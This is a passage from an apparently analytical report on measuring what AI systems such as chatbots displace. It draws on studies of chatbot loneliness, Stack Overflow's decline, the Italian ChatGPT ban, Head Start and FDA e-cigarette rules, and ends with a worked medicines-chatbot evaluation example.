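The findings on heavy use are correlations, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily. People who chose to talk to it longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely or sociable they had been at the start. The chatbot may have caused this, but people whose month went badly may also have talked to it more. Fang and colleagues write in a heading that daily use "impacts loneliness", a stronger claim than their design supports.

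Across the whole sample, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly. All the participants used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change. They point out that holidays or the time of year might explain both.

The average participant used the chatbot for 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for less than 28. Five minutes a day can't directly replace much time with friends, but the effect could be larger if those minutes replaced a phone call that would have led to an evening together.

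A chatbot can also encourage people to see others. Using automated classifiers, Fang and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the text chatbot's messages suggested a social activity, a higher rate than for either voice version. A chatbot's effect on users' social lives may therefore depend on its design as well as on how long they use it.

About 72 percent of participants had never used a companion chatbot, a kind designed to act as a friend or partner, so most were not the people critics worry about most. Those who had used one before ended the trial more dependent on ChatGPT than the others, but this is also a correlation, so the earlier use may not be the cause.

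### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best-documented case of an alternative losing its users to AI is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
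| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database omits deleted questions, so the counts change a little over time, and the true fall was probably even steeper.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of the early decline was due to ChatGPT. It compares Stack Overflow with its Russian version and a similar Chinese site, whose users could not easily access ChatGPT, and with two mathematics forums, because the model was still bad at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to those sites. The paper treats this as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too.

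Stack Overflow was already shrinking before then. Questions had fallen by nearly half since 2014, and many programmers blame moderators who were quick to close questions and rude to beginners. But the earlier decline was much slower. The site received about 60,000 posts a week in late 2022, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that this number had been falling by about 7,000 each year. At that rate, the site would still have received more than 30,000 questions and answers a week in September 2026.

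Easy questions on well-covered topics disappeared first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent of the total in the three years after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow similarly told its critics that developers report asking more advanced questions, in a statement quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026).

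The number of advanced questions can fall sharply even as their share rises, if the total number of questions falls far enough. Han and colleagues measured these shares mainly on questions about the programming language Python. If the shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025.

Early growth in one type of question also seems to have been temporary. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research on questions posted up to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, but those that combined topics in new ways rose by about 1,672 a month. By September 2026, the entire site was receiving fewer questions a month than that increase alone.

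Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found that users who had mainly answered questions also posted fewer answers in the year after ChatGPT's release. Users who had mainly asked questions began posting more answers, but these increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and a smaller share of them were accepted by the people asking. Kim and colleagues note that such a decline can reinforce itself, because contributors who get less help and company in return have less reason to stay.

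### Harm to people who never use the AI

An answer on a public forum can help anyone who later has the same problem, while a chatbot's answer normally stays in one person's chat. As a hypothetical example, suppose a programmer saves 50 minutes by asking a chatbot instead of posting on a forum, where the answer would have saved each later reader 5 minutes. If more than ten of those readers cannot use a chatbot, perhaps because their employers forbid it, they lose more time in total than the programmer saved.

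This loss was probably small at first, because many of the easy questions that disappeared probably repeated old ones and would have added little to the public archive. The archive of roughly 24 million questions remains, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). But it will become less useful as software changes and fewer people post solutions for new versions.

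People who use chatbots could eventually suffer too. Stack Overflow points out that AI companies use its content to train and improve their models, so their tools retain knowledge from its old answers. But models can't learn from answers that people no longer write. Companies may be able to use documentation, code and private chats instead. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that chats belong to the company that runs the chatbot, which would give the leading companies an advantage over competitors that rely on public data.

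People increasingly use AI for convenience but still turn to online communities when a question is complex or trust matters, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), which reports a survey of 217 people and interviews with 11 users. Those communities can serve this purpose only as long as enough people keep answering questions.

Emotional support might erode in a similar way. A peer-support group needs members who reply to one another. If a lonely person stops calling a friend, the friend loses company too, even if that friend has never used a chatbot. Trials that follow only chatbot users would not detect the friend's loss. But Han and colleagues cite research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for social contact, so company may be harder to replace than an answer about code.

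### Users who had no adviser

Defenders of automated advice can reply that many of its users had nobody else to ask. The robo-adviser Betterment managed about $12 billion for 306,000 customers in 2017, an average of about $39,000 each, according to D'Acunto and colleagues' paper. Traditional advisers are too expensive for many people with accounts of that size. The median client in the Vanguard study had ten times that much and could more easily have paid for an adviser.

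Free help was not always available either. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new Stack Overflow users, 49 percent of which ran into problems such as being closed, getting no response or being downvoted without explanation. A beginner whose question would have gone unanswered loses little by asking a chatbot instead.

This argument applies well to people who would never have found help, but less well to those who would only have had to wait. Someone on a therapist's waiting list would eventually get an appointment, so if they leave the list because a chatbot seems good enough, the chatbot has replaced the therapist. Total harm could still fall, as with the busy nurse line, because the next person on the list would be seen sooner.

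Researchers could test whether an AI adviser reduces harm by offering it at random, both to people who have a human adviser and to people who don't. They would record how each group fares and how many people stop seeing their human advisers. The AI's defenders would be right if people without a human adviser do better and most of the others keep theirs. If many people leave a good adviser and do worse, the overall effect depends on how many of the AI's actual users come from each group.

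Such a trial would still miss the effects on everyone else. To study those effects, researchers could compare communities where many people use AI with similar ones where few do. They could measure how long it takes for a forum question to get a useful answer, or whether people who never use a chatbot become lonelier as their friends start using one.

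## Measuring what a system displaces

Nobody can observe what a chatbot's users would have done without it. Researchers can ask them, or record what similar people without access did.

### Asking users what they would have done

A survey is the quickest method. Competition authorities have long used surveys to find out where a shop's customers would go if it closed, which they need to know to judge a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gives its advice in *Good practice in the design and presentation of customer survey evidence*.

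The guide warns that a question can steer people toward certain answers. If customers are asked what they would have done had one branch been closed, they may think of other branches and forget that they could have bought online. The guide therefore recommends asking them to think of "all the options open to you". A question about a chatbot should also make clear that doing nothing is an acceptable answer, or the survey will understate induced use.

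Surveys also depend on people's memory. According to the guide, customers are likely to remember laser eye surgery better than a visit to a convenience store, and most questions to a chatbot are as forgettable as the store visit. The guide suggests asking for facts about the purchase before asking anything hypothetical. A medical survey could first ask what the symptom was, what time the user asked the chatbot about it, and whether the doctor's office was open then. Surveying users on the same day would probably help even more.

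People may also mistakenly say they would have done something, which the guide calls hypothetical bias. They may forget how inconvenient an alternative is, which is part of what the guide calls inertia bias. For example, a user who says they would have called a nurse may not be thinking of the time spent on hold.

A modest error of this kind can matter. Suppose 40 percent of a chatbot's users say they would have called a nurse, but a fifth of the people who would have done something else also give that answer. If *q* is the true share, then 0.4 = q + 0.2(1 − q), so *q* is 25 percent. In the earlier triage example, the chatbot led to 30 harmful misses per 1,000 users, the nurse line to 10, and the other alternatives to an average of 47.5. At those rates, the chatbot prevents about 2.5 misses per 1,000 users if 40 percent would have called a nurse, and about 8 if 25 percent would have.

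Researchers rarely know how large the error is, but they can report how much a plausible error would change the result. *Spending Behavior and Economic Impacts of Urban Digital Consumption Vouchers* (2025) uses survey answers to estimate how much voucher spending replaced ordinary spending and how much was new, with a statistical method that allows for biased answers.

A survey of what a system displaces should sample uses rather than users. Suppose 90 people each consult a chatbot once a month and would otherwise have called a nurse, while 10 people each consult it 30 times a month and would otherwise have done nothing. A survey that counts each person once will find that the chatbot mostly replaces calls to nurses. But the 10 heavy users account for 300 of the 390 uses, so only 23 percent of uses replace a call to a nurse. A developer could avoid this mistake by choosing conversations at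 random and asking users, as each one ends, what they would have done without the chatbot.

The CMA's guide advises against most online panels because people who join them tend to spend more time on the internet than others, and they probably use AI differently too. The guide recommends at least 100 interviews for each group of interest. With 100 interviews, a share near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish it from a break-even share of 47 percent.

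### Diversion ratios

Competition economists summarize where customers go with a diversion ratio. When some customers leave product A, the diversion ratio from A to B is the share of them who switch to B:

Diversion ratio from A to B = customers who switch from A to B / customers who leave A

Suppose a medical chatbot with 1,000 users raises its price and 100 of them leave. If 20 start calling a nurse line, 30 search the web and 50 wait to see whether their symptoms improve, the diversion ratios are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They add up to one as long as waiting counts as an option, so they form a displacement mix for the people who left.

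Those 100 people may not be typical. In the table, the same chatbot is shut down, so all 1,000 users have to do something else. The numbers are invented, and the miss rates come from the earlier triage example.

| Alternative | Harmful misses per 1,000 users | Diversion after a price rise | Diversion after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse line | 10 | 20% | 60% |
| Web search | 40 | 30% | 25% |
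| Waiting | 60 | 50% | 15% |
| Displaced harm per 1,000 users | – | 44 | 25 |

At 30 misses per 1,000 users, the chatbot prevents 14 misses per 1,000 among people who would leave over the price but adds 5 per 1,000 across all its users. A health service can use the first figure to decide whether to subsidize the subscription, but the second shows whether the chatbot has reduced total harm.

*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) shows why a price rise and a product's removal can give different measures of diversion. A price rise measures average diversion only among the customers who leave because of it, while removal measures it among all the product's customers. In a well-known dataset on car buyers, the share who would buy no car was about 30 percent lower when measured by second choices than by small price changes. The paper reports that the CMA usually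 asks shoppers what they would do if a store closed, because too few would leave over a small price rise to give a reliable answer.

A company can also measure diversion by experiment. Conlon and Mortimer removed six top-selling products from vending machines, one or two at a time, and recorded what people bought instead. The machine's owner has sales records for every other product in it. An AI developer that raises a price or removes a feature can count the users who leave but needs someone else's data to learn where they went.

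### Staggered rollouts

When a system reaches some places before others, researchers can compare how use of existing services changes in each. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose a chatbot arrives in one town, and calls to the nurse line there fall from 1,000 to 850 a week. In a second town without the chatbot, calls fall from 800 to 760. Calls fell by 150 in the first town and 40 in the second, so the chatbot's estimated effect is 110 fewer calls a week. If people in the first town use the chatbot 400 times a week, about 28 percent of those uses replace a call.

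This estimate assumes that without the chatbot, calls in the first town would also have fallen by 40. It is an example of the parallel-trends assumption, that the gap between the two places would have stayed the same without the system. If weekly calls in the first town were already falling by 100 each year, the assumption would be wrong and most of the estimated effect would have happened anyway. The estimate also changes if both towns would have had the same percentage fall instead of the same number of lost calls. The effect would then be 100 calls, not 110.

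Researchers usually check whether outcomes in the places were changing in parallel beforehand. According to *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), earlier data often contradict the parallel-trends assumption, and clearly do for the expansion of Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The paper proposes estimates that rely on weaker assumptions, such as that the gap between the places keeps changing at a steady rate.

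Finding no significant difference before adoption is weak reassurance. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examines whether adopting an online consultation system changed the amount of antibiotics that doctors' practices prescribed. Late adopters showed no significant difference in the year before adoption. But when the researchers assumed that the small difference from that year would have continued in a straight line, the system's estimated effect was no longer significant in any later period.

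The assumption is especially doubtful when a company chooses where to launch, since it will probably start where demand is growing. A random launch order would largely solve this. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) shows that when timing is as good as random, researchers can also get much more precise estimates than with the usual method. Rollouts have an advantage over studies of individual users because town-wide totals include the effects on everyone else, such as shorter queues for the nurse line. But a launch date can be a poor measure of use, as the ride-hailing studies found.

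Chatbots often launch everywhere at once, which leaves no places without them for comparison. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) makes a before-and-after comparison instead and repeats it for dates when nothing happened. The change at ChatGPT's launch was within the range of those placebo results. The main comparison ends six months after the launch, before most people had started using ChatGPT. A longer comparison would cover more use, but it would also include the period after search engines began to summarize answers and show Reddit threads more prominently. Those changes push the number of posts in opposite directions, and the paper does not attribute the later trend to ChatGPT.

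*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) studies a staged rollout, in which ChatGPT Search became available without an account on February 5, 2025. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account did not choose when they gained the search feature, so self-selection is less of a problem than in a study of new users. Their use of conventional search did not detectably change overall, but it fell among households that had searched less before.

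### Randomized access and encouragement

Randomization removes the need for parallel trends. If a clinic offers a chatbot to a random half of its patients, any large difference between the halves must come from the offer. When the chatbot is already free to everyone, researchers can instead encourage a random half to use it, perhaps with a reminder. The effect on the people whom the reminder persuades is:

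Effect of use = difference in outcomes between the groups / difference in use between the groups

Suppose that 60 percent of patients who get the reminder use the chatbot, compared with 40 percent of those who don't, and that harmful delays are 24 per 1,000 patients with the reminder and 25 without it. The reminder led one patient in five to use the chatbot, so the chatbot prevented 1 / 0.2 = 5 delays per 1,000 of those patients. This is a net effect, which accounts for whatever those patients would have done otherwise.

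The method fails if the reminder affects outcomes other than through chatbot use, for example by prompting people to call their doctor. If the reminder changes the behavior of one person in five, the trial also needs about 25 times as many participants as one in which everyone follows their assignment. And the method measures the effect only on people who respond to reminders, who may differ from those who use the chatbot unprompted.

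A trial can also pay people to stop using a system. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a two-week experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The comparison group gave up AI for only one day, which reduced the risk that one group would drop out more than the other or that participants would behave as they thought the researchers wanted. People who stopped became less lonely and spent more time with others, even though 84.4 percent of participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity.

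This study provides better evidence on displacement than the earlier MIT and OpenAI trial, in which everyone used a chatbot. But people who valued AI at more than $40 a week had reason not to take part, and they may have had the fewest alternatives. Participants also gave up all AI, so the result does not apply to someone who would replace ChatGPT with another chatbot.

### What the Head Start trial measured

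The trial of Head Start, the free US preschool program discussed earlier, is the clearest example of how displacement affects a randomized result. In the fall of 2002, a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants aged three and four would get a place. Kline and Walters analyzed 3,571 of them. Many families did not do what the lottery implied:

| First-year care | Offered a place | Not offered | Difference |
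|---|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 82.2% | 13.6% | +68.6 points |
| Another preschool | 8.3% | 31.5% | −23.2 points |
| Home care | 9.5% | 55.0% | −45.5 points |

The last column shows the displacement mix. The offer raised Head Start attendance by 68.6 percentage points, of which 23.2 came from other preschools and 45.5 from home. Those shares are the 34 and 66 percent given earlier, and the researchers obtained them without asking any parent a hypothetical question.

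The offer raised first-year test scores by an average of 0.168 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely children's scores vary. Dividing by the increase in attendance gives an effect of 0.247 for the children who attended because of the offer. That figure is the weighted average described earlier:

Overall effect = S × effect compared with other preschools + (1 − S) × effect compared with home care

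Here *S*, the share of children drawn from other preschools, is 0.34. We can estimate the overall effect and *S* from the lottery, but one equation is not enough to find Head Start's separate effects relative to other preschools and to home care. Head Start might be no better than other preschools and 0.37 better than home care, or it might be 0.247 better than both.

Even the overall effect depends on two assumptions besides the lottery, both plausible here. The offer must affect scores only by changing where children go. It must also move children only into Head Start, never between home care and other preschools.

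One way to separate the two effects is to compare groups of children with different mixes of alternatives. Kline and Walters found that the effect of Head Start was smaller in groups where more children would otherwise have attended other preschools, by about 0.03 for every additional 10 percentage points. Extending that line to 0 and 100 percent would give both effects only if every group gained equally from the same switch, and the data contradicted that assumption.

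The researchers therefore modeled how families choose. Children whose parents are keen on preschool may score differently even without it, and researchers cannot observe keenness directly. The model assumes that keenness is related to scores in the same way in every group of children, such as those whose mothers finished high school and those whose mothers did not. Under this assumption, the researchers can estimate the relationship from differences in how the groups responded to the offer, and correct for it. They tested the assumption and found no significant evidence against it.

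In the 2016 version of the study, the estimated effect was 0.370 compared with home care and −0.093 compared with other preschools. The standard errors imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about 0.20 to 0.54 and −0.39 to 0.21. The gain over home care is therefore fairly secure, but the effect compared with other preschools could be positive or negative, and the 2015 version estimated it slightly above zero. Weighting the 2016 estimates by 0.66 and 0.34, respectively, gives about 0.21, close to the 0.247 measured directly.

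Another team, whose work Kline and Walters cite, used different assumptions and only one of the tests. It also found a negligible effect compared with other preschools, but it estimated an effect of 0.21 compared with home care.

The mix also varied with age and time. In the first year, 28 percent of the three-year-olds who switched to Head Start came from other preschools, compared with 41 percent of the four-year-olds. By the second year, when the younger children had turned four and had more alternatives, their figure had risen to 72 percent. By then, nearly half of those who had lost the lottery were in Head Start anyway.

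Substitution changed Head Start's cost as well as its benefit. A place cost about $8,000, but when a child left another subsidized preschool to take it, the public spent less on that preschool. Kline and Walters estimated that counting these savings raised Head Start's return from $1.10 to $1.84 per dollar.

### Lessons for AI trials

Researchers who test an AI system should record what the comparison group does. In a trial of a medical chatbot, they would count nurse calls, web searches, medical visits and untreated illnesses in both groups. The differences between the groups give the displacement mix, as they did for Head Start. A waiting list like the one in the Therabot trial could distort that mix.

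As with Head Start, the overall effect is enough only while new users would otherwise turn to the same mix of alternatives. A health service that wants to apply the result to patients with better access to doctors needs a separate effect for each alternative. It could avoid much of the modeling by asking all participants, before random assignment, where they would normally turn for help. Among people who gave the same answer, comparing those with and without access to the system would then give a fair estimate for that group, even if some had predicted their own behavior badly.

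The comparison group's access to AI will also be hard to control. If nearly everyone in it starts using a free chatbot, the trial will show little difference between the groups, whatever effect the chatbot has. Researchers should therefore measure AI use in both groups throughout and give more weight to early results if the groups' use becomes similar.

### Outages, bans and withdrawals

Systems sometimes go down for reasons unrelated to their users. If a chatbot fails for three hours one evening, researchers can compare the number of calls to a nurse line during the outage with the number during the same hours on other days. If people in the region would normally have asked the chatbot 2,000 medical questions in that time, and the nurse line gets 300 extra calls, then about 15 percent of those questions became calls. But people with less urgent questions may wait for the chatbot to return,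 so researchers can learn little from a short outage about what those people would use instead.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and the service returned late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the four after.

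Italy's ban on ChatGPT had no significant effect on Italian programmers' overall output, though they became less likely to close a reported problem. Less experienced programmers became more productive. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23 percent, an increase that was only marginally significant, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving them faulty code or distracting them.

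Other studies of the same ban reached different results. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that programmers affiliated with an organization were about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two working days. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7 percent fall in productivity. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology had a stock-market reaction about 9 percent worse than less exposed ones. Share prices, however, reflect investors' expectations rather than what workers did.

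The government set the date of the ban, but researchers still chose whom to study, what to count and for how long. A four-day window avoided Easter but left little time to observe how people adapted. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version is more careful than their first, with placebo tests and corrections for examining many outcomes, so the first version's 50 percent figure deserves little weight.

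The ban was also easy to get around. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped within days. As *Beyond Code* explains, people who kept using ChatGPT dilute the estimate. If 40 percent had done so, a measured fall of 8.7 percent would imply a fall of 8.7 / 0.6, or 14.5 percent, among those who lost access. That correction assumes getting around the ban took no time.

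GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard also remained available. The ban therefore allowed a comparison between ChatGPT and a mix of alternatives that included other AI tools. That comparison is right for a decision about ChatGPT alone, but not for estimating how programmers would work without AI. GitHub's records did not distinguish programmers who had switched to another chatbot from those who had asked a colleague.

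Removing a system can have different effects from never having introduced it. During Italy's ChatGPT ban in April 2023, programmers there could still ask questions on a busy Stack Overflow. By September 2026, few people were still posting on the site. A ban now would probably make chatbots look more valuable, partly because they have weakened the alternative. The same caution applies to the Austin riders who bought cars after Uber and Lyft left.

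### Who holds the data

AI developers hold several kinds of data that nobody else can collect:

- logs of when, where and how often people use the system;
- results of price tests and of experiments that withhold a feature;
- exact times and locations of outages;
- surveys of people who cancel.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations without people reading them, followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Conversation logs record what people do with a chatbot, but not any phone call or visit it replaced.

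Public bodies hold records of many alternatives and outcomes. Health services record ambulance calls, nurse-line calls and hospital admissions, courts record evictions and default judgments, and police forces record crashes. These bodies rarely record whether anyone used an AI system first.

A developer and a health service could combine their data without sharing private conversations. The developer could supply the number of medical questions its chatbot received in each district and hour, and the health service could compare those counts with its calls and admissions. District totals would be enough to study an outage or a staggered rollout, and they would not identify which patients had used the chatbot.

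### Choosing a method

The costs and times below are rough, since they depend on the system and on how rare the harm is.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of uses | Low | Weeks | People misjudge what they would have done |
| Price test | Low for the developer | Weeks | It covers only users who leave over the price |
| Staggered rollout | Moderate | Months to years | Places were already changing differently |
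| Randomized offer | High | Months to years | Participants differ from ordinary users |
| Outage or ban | Low | Days to months | People wait or find a way around it |

Surveys are cheap enough to repeat as the users and alternatives change, and a trial can test how accurate they are. Researchers would ask people who were offered the system what they would have done without it, then compare the answers with what the comparison group did. If half the users say they would have called a nurse but the trial shows that only a third of uses replaced a call, researchers can correct later surveys of similar users for the difference.

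## Putting displacement into a safety evaluation

Regulators and analysts in tobacco law, health economics and environmental accounting already have to work out what a new product will displace. AI evaluators could borrow from these fields, though none fits AI exactly.

### The tobacco test

An American company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product, including an e-cigarette. Under *Section 910 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, the FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency judges this by the risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who don't use the product. It must consider whether the product makes existing tobacco users more or less likely to stop and other people more or less likely to start.

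A product much less toxic than a cigarette can therefore fail if most of its buyers would otherwise have used nothing. The earlier snus calculation weighs the same two groups, but the law doesn't set a break-even number.

Because the company has to prove its case, the dispute over e-cigarettes is largely about evidence. The FDA turned down flavored liquids from Triton and Vapetasia because the companies had not supplied a randomized trial, a long-term study of users or similarly robust evidence, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2025). The Supreme Court largely upheld the refusals in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation* reports that by January 2025 the agency had authorized 30 tobacco-flavored and 4 menthol e-cigarettes but none with a sweet flavor.

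The companies see flavored products mainly as a way for smokers to quit. Their lawyer, quoted in Good Morning America's *Unanimous Supreme Court upholds FDA block of flavored vapes*, spoke of the products' "great harm reduction potential". Health groups worry more about teenagers. Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025) reports that the number of young users fell from 5 million in 2019 to 1.63 million in 2024, after the FDA began restricting flavors. But Congress also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in late 2019, and schools closed soon afterward, so the restrictions may explain only part of the fall.

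### An e-cigarette with an age lock

In May 2026, the FDA authorized four e-cigarettes made by Glas, including the first with flavors other than tobacco and menthol (FDA, 2026). Users have to prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone. The device stops working away from the phone, and an app runs random biometric checks. The FDA expected this lock, together with limits on marketing, to keep young people from using the products.

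*FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the agency's six-page memo on the decision. In a three-month study, smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes, but the mango and blueberry flavors did not do significantly better than a tobacco flavor. The FDA had required makers of menthol e-cigarettes to show such an advantage, but it did not require this of Glas because it expected few young people to get past the age lock.

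That reasoning is sound if the lock works, since a product with almost no new users needs only a small benefit among smokers. But if the fruit flavors help no more smokers than the tobacco flavor does, even a few teenagers who get around the lock would make it better to sell the tobacco flavor alone. The study may have missed some benefit, because fruit flavors could attract smokers who would never try the tobacco flavor. The memo doesn't include the number of smokers in the study, so it is hard to tell whether the study could have detected a modest difference.

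Health groups condemned the decision, including the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm in *FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026). The FDA still authorized a Juul device with age verification that August, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*.

The FDA has also faced lawsuits from both sides. In July 2026, pediatricians, health groups and parents sued over a policy that lets some e-cigarettes onto the market without the required review (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). In August, a federal appeals court overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavored products and called the FDA's standard a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The court held that the repeated refusals amounted to a rule,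 which the agency should have opened to public comment (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by publishing its standard of evidence before companies apply.

The tobacco law has other features worth copying. When the FDA refuses a product, it should, where feasible, tell the company what would change the decision. It can require a company to keep records after approval, and it must withdraw the approval if the product no longer passes the test.

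But AI differs from tobacco in two ways. Public-health officials usually count a new nicotine user as a loss, whereas an additional taxi trip or medical question may be valuable. The law also treats any modified tobacco product as new, even if only one ingredient has changed. Developers update AI systems too often for a full review each time, so a regulator would have to specify which changes require one.

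### Health technology assessment

Health services use health technology assessment to decide which treatments to pay for. A trial against a placebo can show that a drug works, but a health service needs to know how much better it is than the care patients already get. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence therefore compares a new treatment with established practice in the National Health Service. Analysts often summarize the result as a ratio:

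Cost per unit of health gained = (cost of new care − cost of current care) / (health with new care − health with current care)

The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as less. This lets analysts add up different harms, such as a stroke and a month of nausea. An evaluator of medical chatbots could use the same unit to add up the harm from missed emergencies and needless hospital visits.

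Analysts come closer to a displacement mix when they estimate how a treatment will affect the health service's budget. They might predict that of 1,000 patients who will take a new migraine drug, 700 would otherwise have taken an older drug and 300 would have had no treatment. They use these shares mainly to work out costs, but could also use them to calculate displaced harm.

A doctor decides who gets a prescription drug and usually knows what the patient was taking before. A chatbot's developer knows much less about what it replaces, because anyone can use it for any purpose. Health technology assessment also focuses on patients, and sometimes their carers, so an evaluator of robotaxis would have to add the effects on pedestrians and other drivers.

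### Consequential life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental damage from making, using and discarding a product. One version, called attributional, assigns the product a share of existing damage. The consequential version estimates what a decision changes, including what other people produce.

Attributional and consequential analyses can give different answers about the emissions from charging an electric car. An attributional analyst might use the grid's average emissions, while a consequential analyst looks for the power station that will run more because of the extra demand. That could be a gas plant even if most of the grid's electricity comes from wind.

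American corn ethanol is the best-known case in which counting indirect effects turned an estimated benefit into an estimated harm. Earlier studies had estimated that its greenhouse-gas emissions were roughly 20 percent lower than gasoline's. In 2008, Timothy Searchinger and colleagues estimated that farmers around the world would clear forest and grassland to replace the corn used for fuel, and that with this clearing included, ethanol would nearly double emissions over 30 years compared with gasoline. Many later estimates of the clearing were much lower, and researchers still disagree about its size. Indirect effects can cancel a modest gain, but estimates of them can be badly wrong.

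AI evaluators can use the consequential approach to avoid crediting a system with removing harm that remains. For example, if one passenger switches from a bus to a robotaxi, the bus still runs and still endangers pedestrians.

A total is usually enough for carbon emissions, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it. With injuries, it also matters who is hurt, because the total may fall while injuries rise among people who never chose the system.

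### A procedure for AI systems

An evaluator could include displacement in seven steps:

1. **Name the decision and the population.** A city deciding whether to license robotaxis should compare them with travel without robotaxis. A company deciding whether to install new software should mostly compare it with the old software.
2. **List the alternatives.** These include doing nothing, and using the system together with an older service, as when a patient asks a chatbot and then sees a doctor.
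3. **Measure the harm of each alternative in one unit.** The figures should include bystanders and cover the same conditions, such as the same streets or kinds of illness.
4. **Estimate the displacement mix as a range.** A survey, a rollout or a trial can supply it, as the previous section explained.
5. **Report the break-even share beside the per-use result.** Readers can then judge for themselves whether the system is likely to attract that share of its uses from riskier alternatives.
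6. **Split the results by user group.** A system may help people with poor alternatives and harm people with good ones.
7. **Monitor after release.** The evaluator should decide in advance which findings will trigger a review.

### A medicines chatbot in three cases

Suppose a regional health service is considering a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and expects 100,000 questions a year. The service measures harm as injuries that put someone in hospital, including injuries to people hit by a driver who was drowsy from a medicine.

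Without the chatbot, people would ask a pharmacist, search the web or take the medicine without checking. In this invented example, asking a pharmacist leads to 5 injuries per 100,000 questions, searching the web to 20, and taking the medicine without checking to 30. The health service is unsure how safe the chatbot is and who will use it, so it considers cases with low, central and high harm.

| | Low | Central | High |
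|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries with the chatbot | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Would have asked a pharmacist | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Would have searched the web | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Would not have checked | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Injuries without the chatbot | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| Change in injuries | 12 fewer | 5 fewer | 2 more |
| Break-even share | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Share from riskier alternatives | 80% | 60% | 40% |

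The two riskier alternatives, searching and not checking, average 25 injuries in every case. The break-even share in the central case is therefore (12 − 5) / (25 − 5), or 35 percent.

The chatbot is at least 25 percent safer than a web search in all three cases. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure while the chatbot put two more people in hospital each year.

Either pessimistic assumption alone would leave a small benefit. If the chatbot caused 15 injuries but had the central mix of users, it would still prevent a net 2. If it caused 12 but 60 percent of its users would have asked a pharmacist, it would prevent a net 1. The health service should worry most about both happening together. This could occur if many people stop asking pharmacists about complicated combinations of medicines, which the chatbot may handle worst.

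The benefit also differs between day and night. Suppose 60,000 of the questions come during the day and 40,000 at night, when few pharmacies are open. In the central case, 60 percent of the daytime questions and 10 percent of the nighttime ones would have gone to a pharmacist. If the chatbot is equally safe at all hours, it prevents 0.6 injuries a year during the day and 4.4 at night.

### Monitoring and a trigger for review

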